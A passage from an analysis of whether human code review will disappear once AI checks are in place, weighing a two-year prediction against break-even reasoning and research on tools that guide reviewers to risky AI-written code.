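| Manual review disappears | Close to zero after AI checks | Adds little to AI checks | Kept down by tests and quick reverts | Close to zero |

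Skrygan could well be right about routine changes, where review already fails the break-even test unless K is high. Two years seems too short for login code and customers' records, because p would have to fall a lot and companies would need evidence that it had. JetBrains is still studying how to help human reviewers, and its researchers, with Lund University, recommend tools that point people to the parts of AI-written code that need a closer look. Such tools would raise d or lower C, making human review worth keeping for longer.
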